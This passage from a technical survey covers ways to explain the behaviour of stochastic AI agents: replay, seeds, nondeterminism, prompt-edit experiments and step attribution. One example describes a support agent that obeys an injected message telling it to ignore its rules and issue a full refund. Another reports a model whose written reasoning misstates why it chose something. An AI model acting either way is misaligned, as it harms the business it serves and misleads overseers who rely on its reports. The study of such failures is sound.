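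Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states, covering six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in the run. They checked that each restored copy matched its snapshot by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. This check worked well for everything the snapshot contained. When they deliberately changed single fields in 45 trials, comparing hashes detected every change.

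They then ran the original and the restored copies with the same seed and counted the states in which the two diverged:

| Compared with the live run | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Second run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
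| Restored snapshot, generator's position also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The tool failures came from a random number generator shared by the whole program, and the snapshot did not record the generator's position in its sequence. Setting the seed sent the generator back to the beginning, but the live run had already used some of the numbers. Saving the position with the snapshot removed every divergence.

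Reusing the seed without the position was hardly better than using unrelated numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp observed divergence in 38% and 83% of states, and calculated that two independent sequences would have diverged in about 45% and 84%. Many of the matches were probably luck. At the lower failure rate, the live runs averaged about seven further calls, and two unrelated sequences of seven calls would both have no failures about half the time.

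Comparing restored copies with one another, or comparing final grades, would have missed the fault. Five copies restored with the same seed agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with a separate run, either live or rebuilt from the start, exposed the error. The final grade never differed in any condition because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so the divergence was harmless in this experiment for someone who cares only about the grade. A language model might react to a failed call by giving up or trying another tool, and whether this would change its results has not been measured.

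The divergence rates apply to this environment and script, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the 24 states deliberately, not at random. Even in a random sample, 0 of 24 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Restoring the generator's position fixes only the omission they knew about. The benchmark's own software runs several tasks at once on one shared generator, so the order of the draws could vary with timing. In a second environment, AppWorld, the program kept using databases it had already loaded into memory and silently ignored the restored files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this by comparing fingerprints, then fixed it.

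### Exact replay and equal distributions

How closely a restored agent must match the original depends on the kind of explanation. A fixed-seed explanation needs exact replay, so with the original noise and no edit, the restored agent must do exactly what the live agent did. An interventional explanation needs only equal distributions, so individual runs may differ as long as the restored agent does each thing as often as the original would over fresh draws. A snapshot can fail the first requirement and still meet the second. In the AgentCE-Bench experiment, the restored tools failed at different moments than in the original run, but they still had a 5% or 20% chance of failing on each call.

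Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should measure whichever property they rely on and report the result. To test exact replay, researchers should restore many states, continue without an edit, and report how often the continuation matches a separate reference run. To test whether distributions are equal, they should choose an outcome and a tolerable margin in advance, then use repeated runs to show that the two agents differ by less than the margin. In both cases they should also show that the check can detect a fault, as the 45 deliberate changes showed for the hash.

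The second check can require many runs. Suppose a developer wants to show that a restored refund agent's approval rate is within 5 percentage points of the live agent's 80%. With 100 runs of each, the difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so even identical approval rates would not show this. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points takes about 500 runs of each. Restored copies that share a seed don't count as separate runs, since they repeat one result. With the benchmark's default seed, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's 24 states produced only four distinct live sequences of tool failures.

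None of the reviewed replay methods reported a measured rate of agreement that matched its claims. *Causal Agent Replay* came closest. It proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the original ones, but gives no figure. It also notes that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time.

### Why a hosted model varies at temperature zero

Matching every draw is not enough if the model's probabilities change between runs. On a shared server they change slightly, because the order of addition can vary and affects rounding. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

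Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs of a language model to changes in batch size. To keep all the processors busy, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches of customers' requests, which can change the results. The paper rejects the common explanation that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab's engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

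The effect on text can be large. The engineers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers made the software split its sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

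LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. But operators have to control more than the batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the output at temperature zero, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

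The same rounding differences affect sampling with a fixed seed, because a draw close to the boundary between two tokens can fall on either side of it. The risk grows with the length of the run. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a run of 1,000 tokens would be identical when repeated about 90% of the time, but a run of 20,000 tokens only about 14%. Microsoft warns Azure OpenAI customers that requests with a higher output length limit are generally less repeatable, even with a seed.

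Pakhomov and Nijkamp also compared a hosted model with one they served themselves. When they resent requests to the hosted model with exactly the same text and seed, at temperature 1, none of the four comparable calls gave the same output, whereas all 34 calls to their own server did. Four calls are too few to estimate a rate, and the seed may never have reached the hosted model, because the requests passed through an intermediary. The sample was small partly because an agent's later requests contain its earlier outputs, so after one mismatch the next request is usually different too, and its output can't be compared.

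Even if temperature zero made a hosted model repeatable, it would turn it into a different agent. Suppose the refund agent makes its decision with a single token, and approves the original message with a probability of 80% and the edited one with a probability of 30%. At temperature zero it would always approve the original and always refuse the edited one, so every approval would depend on the sentence. For the agent that customers deal with, between 62.5% and 87.5% of approvals depend on it. An edit that cut the probability of approval from 80% to 55% would seem to have no effect at temperature zero.

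### What providers let customers control

In documentation from 2026, OpenAI (*Create chat completion*), Google Cloud (*Content generation parameters*) and Microsoft all describe a seed setting, but they promise only a "best effort" to repeat an output and say they do not guarantee it. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, also from 2026, Anthropic lists no seed setting and tells customers to leave out temperature and the two related sampling controls.

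Support for temperature depends on the model. According to a user's table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling controls, and GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only with reasoning turned off. Schmalbach, a software developer who writes about language models, cites Google's migration guide as showing that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three sampling controls.

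| Provider | Seed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deprecated in the Chat Completions interface, where it is best effort; missing from the Responses interface, according to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* | From 0 to 2, on models that accept it |
| Google Cloud | Best effort | No effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | None listed | Customers should leave it out; some values cause an error |

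A setting that is silently ignored is more dangerous to an investigator than one that causes an error. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers, states that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request with a non-default temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, ignores the temperature when the model is Claude Opus 4.7. An investigator who sets the temperature to zero there will get a normal reply and may wrongly believe that sampling was off.

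OpenAI also offers a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of the servers behind a reply. According to OpenAI, a changed code means the company has changed its systems, so outputs may differ. An investigator can use the code to detect that two sets of runs are not comparable. But an unchanged code does not guarantee that runs are repeatable, because the batch size can still vary.

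Some providers also restrict what an investigator can hold fixed after an edit. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that customers send back with the next request, and each block is valid only with the exact conversation that preceded it. If an investigator deletes the sentence from the customer's message but sends back the reasoning that followed it, Anthropic's system returns an error. The investigator can remove the reasoning too, but then the edited run lacks both the sentence and the reasoning. For a fair comparison, the investigator should also remove the reasoning from the unedited run.

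### What stays out of reach

Without control of the draws, a customer cannot test the single-run claim, measure t, or find out what the agent would do with its sampling switched off. A provider's best-effort seed doesn't solve this unless the customer first measures how often unedited requests give the same output. Even a high rate would show only that the draws match when nothing changes. An edit could still shift them, and the customer cannot tie the provider's draws to events.

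The approval rates can still be measured, as long as the provider doesn't change the model between the two sets of runs. Alternating the original and edited messages protects against this, because any change then affects both about equally.

A shop that uses a hosted model can also do better than its customers, because it controls its own tools, though not the model. Suppose it records whether each order lookup worked and replays that result with the edited message. In the earlier example, the approval rates were 90% and 35% when the lookup worked, so between 61% and 72% of those approvals depended on the sentence. When the lookup timed out, the rates were 40% and 10%, so the share was between 75% and 100%. Nine in ten approvals followed a lookup that worked, so the range for all approvals narrows from between 62.5% and 87.5% to between 62.5% and 75%. This halves the uncertainty without the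 shop seeing any of the model's draws. The rest comes from those draws and from anything else the shop hasn't recorded.

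## How are explanations found when the agent can only be run again?

An auditor who can neither record nor set an agent's random draws can still find interventional explanations, because these depend only on how often the agent produces each output. The auditor only needs to edit the input, run the agent many times on each version and compare the outputs. But chance differences can easily be mistaken for effects of the edit, so the number of runs and the order of the steps affect how reliable the explanations are.

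### The procedure

1. Write down the behaviour as a question that a single run can answer, such as "Did the agent approve the refund?"
2. Choose a score that summarises many runs, such as the approval rate, and a threshold for it to cross.
3. Run the unedited input many times to estimate its score.
4. Change one thing in the input.
5. Run the edited input as many times, and ask the same question about each run.
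6. Compare the two scores.
7. If the edit seems to work, test it again on fresh runs.

The auditor should settle the question, score and threshold before seeing any results. Suppose the refund agent sometimes offers store credit instead of money. If the auditor decides whether store credit counts as an approval after seeing which edits lead to it, they can unintentionally make a useless edit look effective.

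An edit also tends to change more than the auditor intends. Deleting "I have been a customer for ten years" shortens the message and may leave the next sentence without its context. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead is a useful control. If the approval rate falls just as much, the loss of the information about the ten years is probably not what lowered it in the first test.

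### Hiding the words of a prompt

Goethals and colleagues automated most of this procedure for language models. Their algorithm, PCE-1, takes a prompt, a model and a classifier that scores each output for some quality, such as toxicity. It then

- generates a batch of outputs from the original prompt, and stops if their combined score is not above the threshold, since there is then nothing to explain,
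- replaces each word in turn with underscores, generates a new batch and records the score,
- reports every single word whose removal brings the score below the threshold, and
- tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skips any combination that contains one it has already reported.

The last rule is meant to keep the explanations irreducible. In the experiments, each batch had 10 outputs, or 100 for toxicity because toxic outputs are rare. The search stopped after finding five explanations or running for 60 seconds.

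In one experiment, two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-2 1B, wrote news stories from real headlines, and a classifier labelled each story as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Llama's count fell to 3 when the algorithm hid "RFK". OLMo's fell to 0 without "Trump", but also to 1 without the word "to".

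Many of the other explanations are equally unexpected. Llama continued the prompt "As such, he is playing directly into the hands" with toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Hiding any one of the words "he", "directly", "the" or "hands" reduced this to 0 of 100, which is very unlikely to be luck. Each of these words may matter, or the underscores that replaced them may have made the prompt look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which a model would continue differently whichever word was missing. Adding a blank without hiding any words would help to tell these possibilities apart.

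Goethals and colleagues also tested whether the explanations carried over to new prompts. They took the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning stories and found 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for headlines picked at random. This difference could come from the topics rather than the words, because headlines that mention "Netanyahu" are about different events from most others. In a second test, they kept the topics and replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share fell to 31.4%, which is better evidence that the wording matters.

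The other follow-up results are weaker. Prompts built from five words that the algorithm picked out of toxic prompts led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for five random words from the same prompts. With 100 samples of each and standard deviations of about 14 and 16 percentage points, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. On longer story prompts, paraphrasing the sentences that the algorithm picked out lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

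### Averages, rates and rare events

When outputs are scored on a scale, the way those scores are summarized can change which part of the prompt counts as the explanation. Suppose a model gets the prompt "Create a horrible story about a dog in a war", and a classifier rates each story from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The figures below are invented.

| Prompt | Stories rated −0.9 | Stories rated −0.1 | Stories rated 0.8 | Average |
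|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0% | 20% | −0.56 |
| Without "horrible" | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Without "in a war" | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.10 |

If the user wants the average to be above zero, the explanation is the word "horrible". If the user wants fewer than 5% of stories to be very negative, the explanation is the phrase "in a war", and deleting "horrible" does not lower that share enough. Both goals are reasonable, since a magazine that wants a cheerful tone overall might care about the average, while a publisher of children's books might care about the worst stories.

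For a yes-or-no decision such as a refund, the average is the rate of yes decisions, so only the threshold is left to choose. Goethals and colleagues set it at 5 in 100 for toxicity. Even the worst prompt they mention led to toxic text in only 27 of 100 runs, so a threshold of one half would have been useless.

### How chance produces explanations

Ten runs per edit are better than one, but they don't prevent false explanations. Suppose a prompt has 20 words and none of them matters, so the behaviour occurs 60% of the time whichever word the auditor hides. A word passes the test if the behaviour occurs in fewer than half of its ten runs. Each word therefore has a 16.6% chance of passing by luck. If the batches are independent, the chance that at least one word passes is 1 − 0.834²⁰, or about 97%, and on average about three words pass.

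It also matters whether a score of exactly 5 out of 10 counts as a pass, as it does in the published results of Goethals and colleagues. In the example above, counting it would raise each word's chance of passing to 37%, and about seven useless words would pass. The risk is much smaller for most of their headlines, which scored between 8 and 10 out of 10. At a true rate of 80%, a useless word scores 5 or less only about 3% of the time.

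Searching combinations of words adds more chances for error, since 20 words form 190 pairs. A false pass can also keep the search from finding a real explanation. Suppose two words matter only together, so that hiding either one alone leaves the rate at 60%. There is a 30% chance that at least one of them passes alone by luck, and PCE-1 would then never test the pair.

Another error comes from how auditors pick the prompts they investigate. A prompt with a true rate of 60% shows the behaviour in eight or more of ten runs about 17% of the time. If an auditor investigates only prompts that scored that high, the prompts' true rates will tend to be lower than their scores, and any edit will seem to reduce the behaviour. Running the original prompt again and comparing edits with the new runs removes this bias.

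The table shows how precisely the runs measure the effect of a single edit chosen in advance. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the refund agent, assuming that the observed rates exactly match the true rates of 80% and 30%. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, and an extension of it for differences.

| Runs of each message | Approval rate with the sentence | Approval rate without it | Difference in percentage points |
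|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 11–60% | 7–74 |
| 30 | 63–90% | 17–48% | 25–67 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 22–40% | 37–60 |

So ten runs of each message can show that the sentence raises the approval rate, but they give little idea of how much. They cannot show that removing the sentence brings the rate below 50%, because the interval without it extends to 60%. Thirty runs are barely enough to show that it does.

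Estimating the rate of a rare event takes far more runs. If an edited prompt leads to no toxic text in 100 runs, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%, because a rate of 3% or more would give that result less than 5% of the time. In general, zero events in n runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without toxic text. Finding none in 100 runs is therefore weak evidence that an edit practically eliminates the problem.

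One way to reduce false explanations is to use a stricter threshold. With 20 edits and ten runs of each, accepting an edit only if the behaviour appears in at most one run reduces the chance of any false explanation from 97% to about 3%. However, a word whose removal really lowers the behaviour's rate from 60% to 30% would then fail the test 85% of the time.

Confirming on fresh runs works better. The auditor can screen each of the 20 words with ten runs, then run each word that passes another 100 times. The behaviour must again occur in fewer than half of these new runs. A word with no effect must now pass twice by chance, and the probability that any of the 20 does so is about 5%. The word that lowers the rate to 30% passes both tests 85% of the time. If no word matters, the search takes about 530 runs on average. Giving every word 100 runs without screening would take 2,000 runs and leave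 a 29% chance of a false explanation, because a word with no effect would need to pass only once by chance.

The auditor must not add the ten screening runs to the 100 new ones. Words reached the second round because their first scores were low, so those scores are biased. The auditor should also report how many edits they tried, since a reader who sees only the successful ones cannot judge how likely they are to be due to chance.

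### Investigating many behaviours at once

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a larger system in which language models carry out the whole investigation. CHIVE starts from tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for surprising behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

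The investigator then tries between 5 and 15 edits. The target model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every response. A judge then rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The judge works independently of the investigator, but both are Opus 4.6, so they could make the same mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat only the measured rates as ground truth, not the explanation or the judge's rating. Model usage costs about one or two dollars per investigation, excluding the target model.

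In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the parameter names were misleading it, and tried others:

| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the wrong range |
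|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The failed edits were just as useful, because they ruled out other explanations. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time with the rest of the code removed, so the surrounding code was not the cause. A comment explaining what the two parameters did lowered the rate only to 73%.

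The investigator's clearest result came from renaming both parameters, but at a threshold of 50% this is not an explanation by the definition used so far. Renaming either parameter alone is enough to get below 50%, so the change to both is reducible. At a threshold of 5%, only renaming both works. But 7% is two responses out of 30 and 3% is one, so the data can't show that the second change adds anything.

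To build a test from these investigations, Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear results. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. With 30 responses to each prompt, the chance that an edit with no effect moves the measured rate by 50 points is below one in a thousand, so even a long search should produce few false explanations. The 15-point limit is less reliable, because an edit that really lowers the rate from 60% to 40% would show a change of 15 points or less about a third of the time. The team also had another agent redo each edit from a verbal description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up.

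Reading the conversation was a poor substitute for running the edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, even though unclear cases had been left out. Tools that read Gemma's internal activations did not help. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, Opus scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. They add that most of the behaviours they tested were fairly simple, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. For the behaviours tested, at least, an auditor who can only run the agent loses little by not seeing its activations.

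A model's own reasoning can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always picked it, and its written reasoning gave the programme's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the programme to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so position mattered much more than the reasoning suggested.

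Models can learn to predict such results about themselves. After training on tens of thousands of edits and their outcomes, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer in roughly 86% of cases, up from 50% before training. The training had not covered this kind of question. But in a broader test, a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The training therefore seems to teach general patterns in how Qwen behaves, and there is no sign that Qwen uses its own internal state to make the predictions.

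### Saving runs by sharing random draws

An auditor who does have some control over the draws can get the same precision from fewer runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, study this for comparisons between models. Both models answer the same question with the same random draws, so neither has better luck than the other. The average difference between their scores stays the same, but its variance changes:

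variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the two scores under shared draws.

If shared draws tend to make both models succeed or fail together, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls.

The same identity applies to two versions of a message. For the refund agent, if removing the sentence never causes a refund, the identity gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.37, which is the reduction of about a third described earlier. Sharing draws stops helping once removing the sentence causes a refund in more than 6% of draws.

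Sharing random draws helps most when an edit has no effect. Suppose the agent approves 80% of the time with either greeting and makes its decision with a single token. With separate draws, the variance of the difference between two runs is 0.32, and ten runs of each message could easily show a gap of 20 points. With Gumbel-max sampling and shared draws, the agent makes the same decision in every pair, so the greeting is never mistaken for an explanation. Sharing draws helps less with longer replies, because once the two texts differ, they diverge further.

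Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much shared draws reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on multiple-choice questions. They needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters at the same precision on computer science questions. The reduction was as high as 75% for more similar models and almost zero for very different ones. They did not test edited prompts, but a small edit to one model's prompt often changes its token probabilities only slightly, so it is reasonable to expect a reduction there too. The method requires either a seed that works for both runs or access to the token probabilities, and most customers of hosted models have neither.

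Shared draws can also change a result, if the auditor counts wins instead of subtracting averages. Many rankings of language models work by showing a judge two answers to the same question and recording which one wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions, each of which has one good and one bad answer. The table shows how often each model gives the good answer, and how often it beats the other two on average:

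| Model | Good answers, question 1 | Good answers, question 2 | Wins, separate draws | Wins, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model A ranks last with separate draws and first with shared draws, and more data would not make the two rankings agree. With separate draws, a model can win because the other model's draw was unlucky. On the first question, C is the better model, but A still beats it in 20% of comparisons with separate draws. With shared draws and a stable sampler, A never beats C on that question.

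Counting each tie as half a win avoids this reversal. Since there are only two possible answers, the ranking then follows the averages over the two questions (70% for A, 69.5% for C and 69% for B), however the draws are paired. The disagreement comes from giving ties no weight, because shared draws produce many more ties than separate draws. In a test on 500 real user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama model and a compressed version of it ranked joint first with separate draws, but the original ranked first alone with shared draws.

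The same problem can arise with explanations if an auditor pairs each run of the original message with a run of the edited one and counts how often an approval turns into a refusal. For the refund agent, this happens in 56% of pairs with separate draws and, if removal never causes a refund, in 50% with shared draws. For the greeting, the figures are 16% and 0%. The difference between the approval rates is the same either way, so it is the safer figure to report.

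### Versions for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment that keeps changing, so an explanation may no longer hold by the time a user has made the change it suggests. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) took this into account in *RACCER*. Given a situation and an action the user would have preferred, their algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a new situation in which the agent would take that action. It favours sequences that are short, that the agent itself would be likely to follow, and that reliably lead to the desired result.

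They call this reliability stochastic certainty. To estimate it, the algorithm plays out the same sequence ten times from the same starting point and counts how often the agent then takes the preferred action. In one of their test games, an agent has to shoot a dragon, but trees can grow back and block its line of fire while it is getting into position, so an explanation that worked once might fail the next time. With only ten simulations, if the measured certainty is 80%, the true certainty could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, as with the refund agent.

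In this game, RACCER's explanations had an average uncertainty of 0.18, compared with 0.99 for an earlier method that ignored the order and randomness of events. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which gave the worst possible score of 1 to any explanation that the agent could not be shown to reach within 20 actions. In a more informative study with 121 participants, people who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's next action correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for those who saw the earlier method's. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given goal.

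The algorithm needs a simulator that can return to the same situation repeatedly. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the algorithm as independent of the model's internals, but it uses the agent's own estimates of how good each action is to work out which actions the agent would be likely to take. Someone who can only run the agent would have to estimate those likelihoods from repeated runs.

Another approach changes the policy rather than the situation. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for the smallest change to a policy that keeps the probability of a bad outcome below a chosen limit. Its example is an impatient loan applicant whose application is rejected 41.1% of the time. When the bank asks for changes to the form, the applicant gives up 70% of the time and resubmits 30%. To lower the rejection rate to 20%, the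 applicant only needs to resubmit 86% of the time at that step.

"Smallest" here combines three measures: the number of situations in which the policy changes, the average size of the change and the largest single change. Finding the best policy is a hard optimisation problem, but it took about a second on average for models built from two sets of bank loan records. For much larger models built from music-streaming sessions, many searches ran out of time.

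This method calculates the probabilities exactly, so it avoids the sampling error that comes with estimating them from ten or 30 runs. Its error comes from the model of the environment, which Kobialka and colleagues learned from recorded data. If the records understate how often the bank rejects resubmitted forms, the advice to resubmit will look better than it is. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, also from 2025, distinguishes minimally altered policies from explanations that change the scenario itself. For the loan applicant, the altered policy is more useful because it shows what to do next, though it does not identify which feature of the application led the bank to ask for changes.

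## Which step in a long run made the difference?

An agent often takes many steps to reach an outcome, and after a failure the developer wants to know which step to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, so it is the wrong step to fix.

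Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find the decisive step. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, the best automated judges pick the right step only about 14% of the time. The alternative is to go back to a step, change something there and let the agent continue.

### Why redrawing one step redraws the rest

The simplest change a developer can make is to keep everything before the step, draw the agent's action again from the same policy, and let the agent carry on. If the failure becomes rarer over many such continuations, the step seems to have mattered, but the agent also makes all its later choices again, and any of those could have prevented the failure.

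Suppose the refund agent takes three steps. It looks up the order, decides whether to approve the refund, and issues it if approved. The lookup doesn't affect the decision. The decision is wrong in 20% of fresh draws. After a wrong decision, the agent issues the refund 95% of the time and notices its mistake the other 5%. In the run under investigation, the agent wrongly issued a refund.

| First step redrawn | Continuations that end in a wrong refund | Drop from the actual run |
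|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 19% | 81 points |
| Decision | 19% | 81 points |
| Issuing the refund | 95% | 5 points |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, only because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision.

### The latest step with a clear effect

Causal Agent Replay is an open-source tool built around this kind of experiment. At any step, a developer can use it to

- redraw the agent's action,
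- force a particular action,
- replace the result that a tool returned,
- edit the history that the agent sees, or
- switch to a different model from that step on.

To find the cause of a failure, the tool redraws each step in turn, runs several continuations, and computes a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate. It then names the latest step whose interval excludes zero, on the reasoning that this was the last point at which a new choice could still have prevented the failure. In the table, the rule correctly skips the lookup because the decision comes later and has a clear effect.

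However, the step that the rule picks can change with the number of continuations. Issuing the refund also has an effect, but only 5 points. With a standard bootstrap interval, which the tool would get by repeatedly resampling its own results, a step passes if at least four continuations avoid the refund. The chance that the issuing step passes is 0.1% with 10 continuations, 6% with 30, 74% with 100 and 99% with 200. A developer who runs 10 continuations will almost always blame the decision, while one who runs 200 will almost always blame the step that carried it out. Scoring errors can also change the result. If a language model judges the outcomes and mistakes 5% of wrong refunds for correct ones, even a final step that could never have prevented the wrong refund will appear to have a 5-point effect.

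Comparing each row of the table with the next is safer. Keeping the actual lookup leaves the risk at 19%, so the lookup added nothing. Keeping the actual decision as well raises the risk to 95%, so the decision added 76 points. Issuing the refund added the remaining 5. Running more continuations makes these figures more precise but doesn't change which step gets the blame.

### When two steps fail together

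Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if the agent misreads the return deadline and a separate fraud check misses the problem. Each mistake independently has a probability of 0.3 when its step is redrawn, and both happened in the actual run.

If the developer redraws a step while holding the other step's mistake in place, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. If the other step is redrawn too, instead of held in place, redrawing this step lowers the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of only 0.21. Neither figure works as a share of the blame, because the two shares should add up to 0.91, the drop in the chance of failure when both steps are redrawn. Two effects of 0.7 add up to 1.4, and two of 0.21 add up to 0.42. Comparing successive rows, as in the previous example, would give 0.21 to whichever step came first and 0.7 to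 the other.

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages a step's effect over every possible order of fixing the steps at their actual values. With two steps there are two orders, so each step gets (0.7 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455, and the shares add up to 0.91. Causal Agent Replay estimates these shares by sampling orders at random. In a test with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, it gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45. All three shares added up to 0.909, so the irrelevant step must have received about 0.02.

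That is a good match, but the tool's validation used only synthetic models with known answers, where the Shapley method is easier to apply. To compute the shares, the developer sometimes has to redraw an early step while holding a later one at its actual value. In the three-step example, this means forcing the agent to issue the refund even when the redrawn decision is to refuse it. The refund then always goes out, and the Shapley shares are 0.38 for the decision and 0.43 for issuing the refund, so the step that only carried out the decision gets the larger share.

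### Replacing a step with a corrected one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting a step would have made a failed run succeed. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system works out what would have followed each one, and counts the step as responsible if at least one leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues compared this with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, in which the model criticises its answer and writes a new one. Each method tried to repair its own failures.

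| Benchmark | CausalFlow's failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Repaired by Self-Refine | Repaired by Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions with browsing) | 335 | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

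In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, usually with small edits. But the comparison with the other two methods favours it, because its correction prompt included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly, while their published prompts do not include the answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues left the answer out, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp, barely changed on GSM8K, and rose on MBPP. The GSM8K result is also less impressive than it looks, because CausalFlow needs the agent to write its solution in a structured format. This lowered the agent's initial accuracy to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to the 88.1% that the model achieved without the format.

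MBPP is also the only benchmark on which the system tested repairs by running code. On the others, a language model predicted or graded the result. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks and found that about 91% and 86% of those they could judge were correct.

The score has a more basic weakness as a way of finding causes, because some continuations will succeed by luck if the agent samples its later steps again. Suppose 30% succeed whatever happens at an irrelevant step. At least one of three attempts would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, so the system would usually label that step responsible. Chance seems to have played a part in the experiments. Three repetitions on the same 12 failed GSM8K runs repaired 7, 8 and 6 of them. Bonagiri and colleagues also report that only 68–84% of the steps labelled responsible had a correction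 that passed validation. By their definitions this should be 100%, so some successes probably did not recur.

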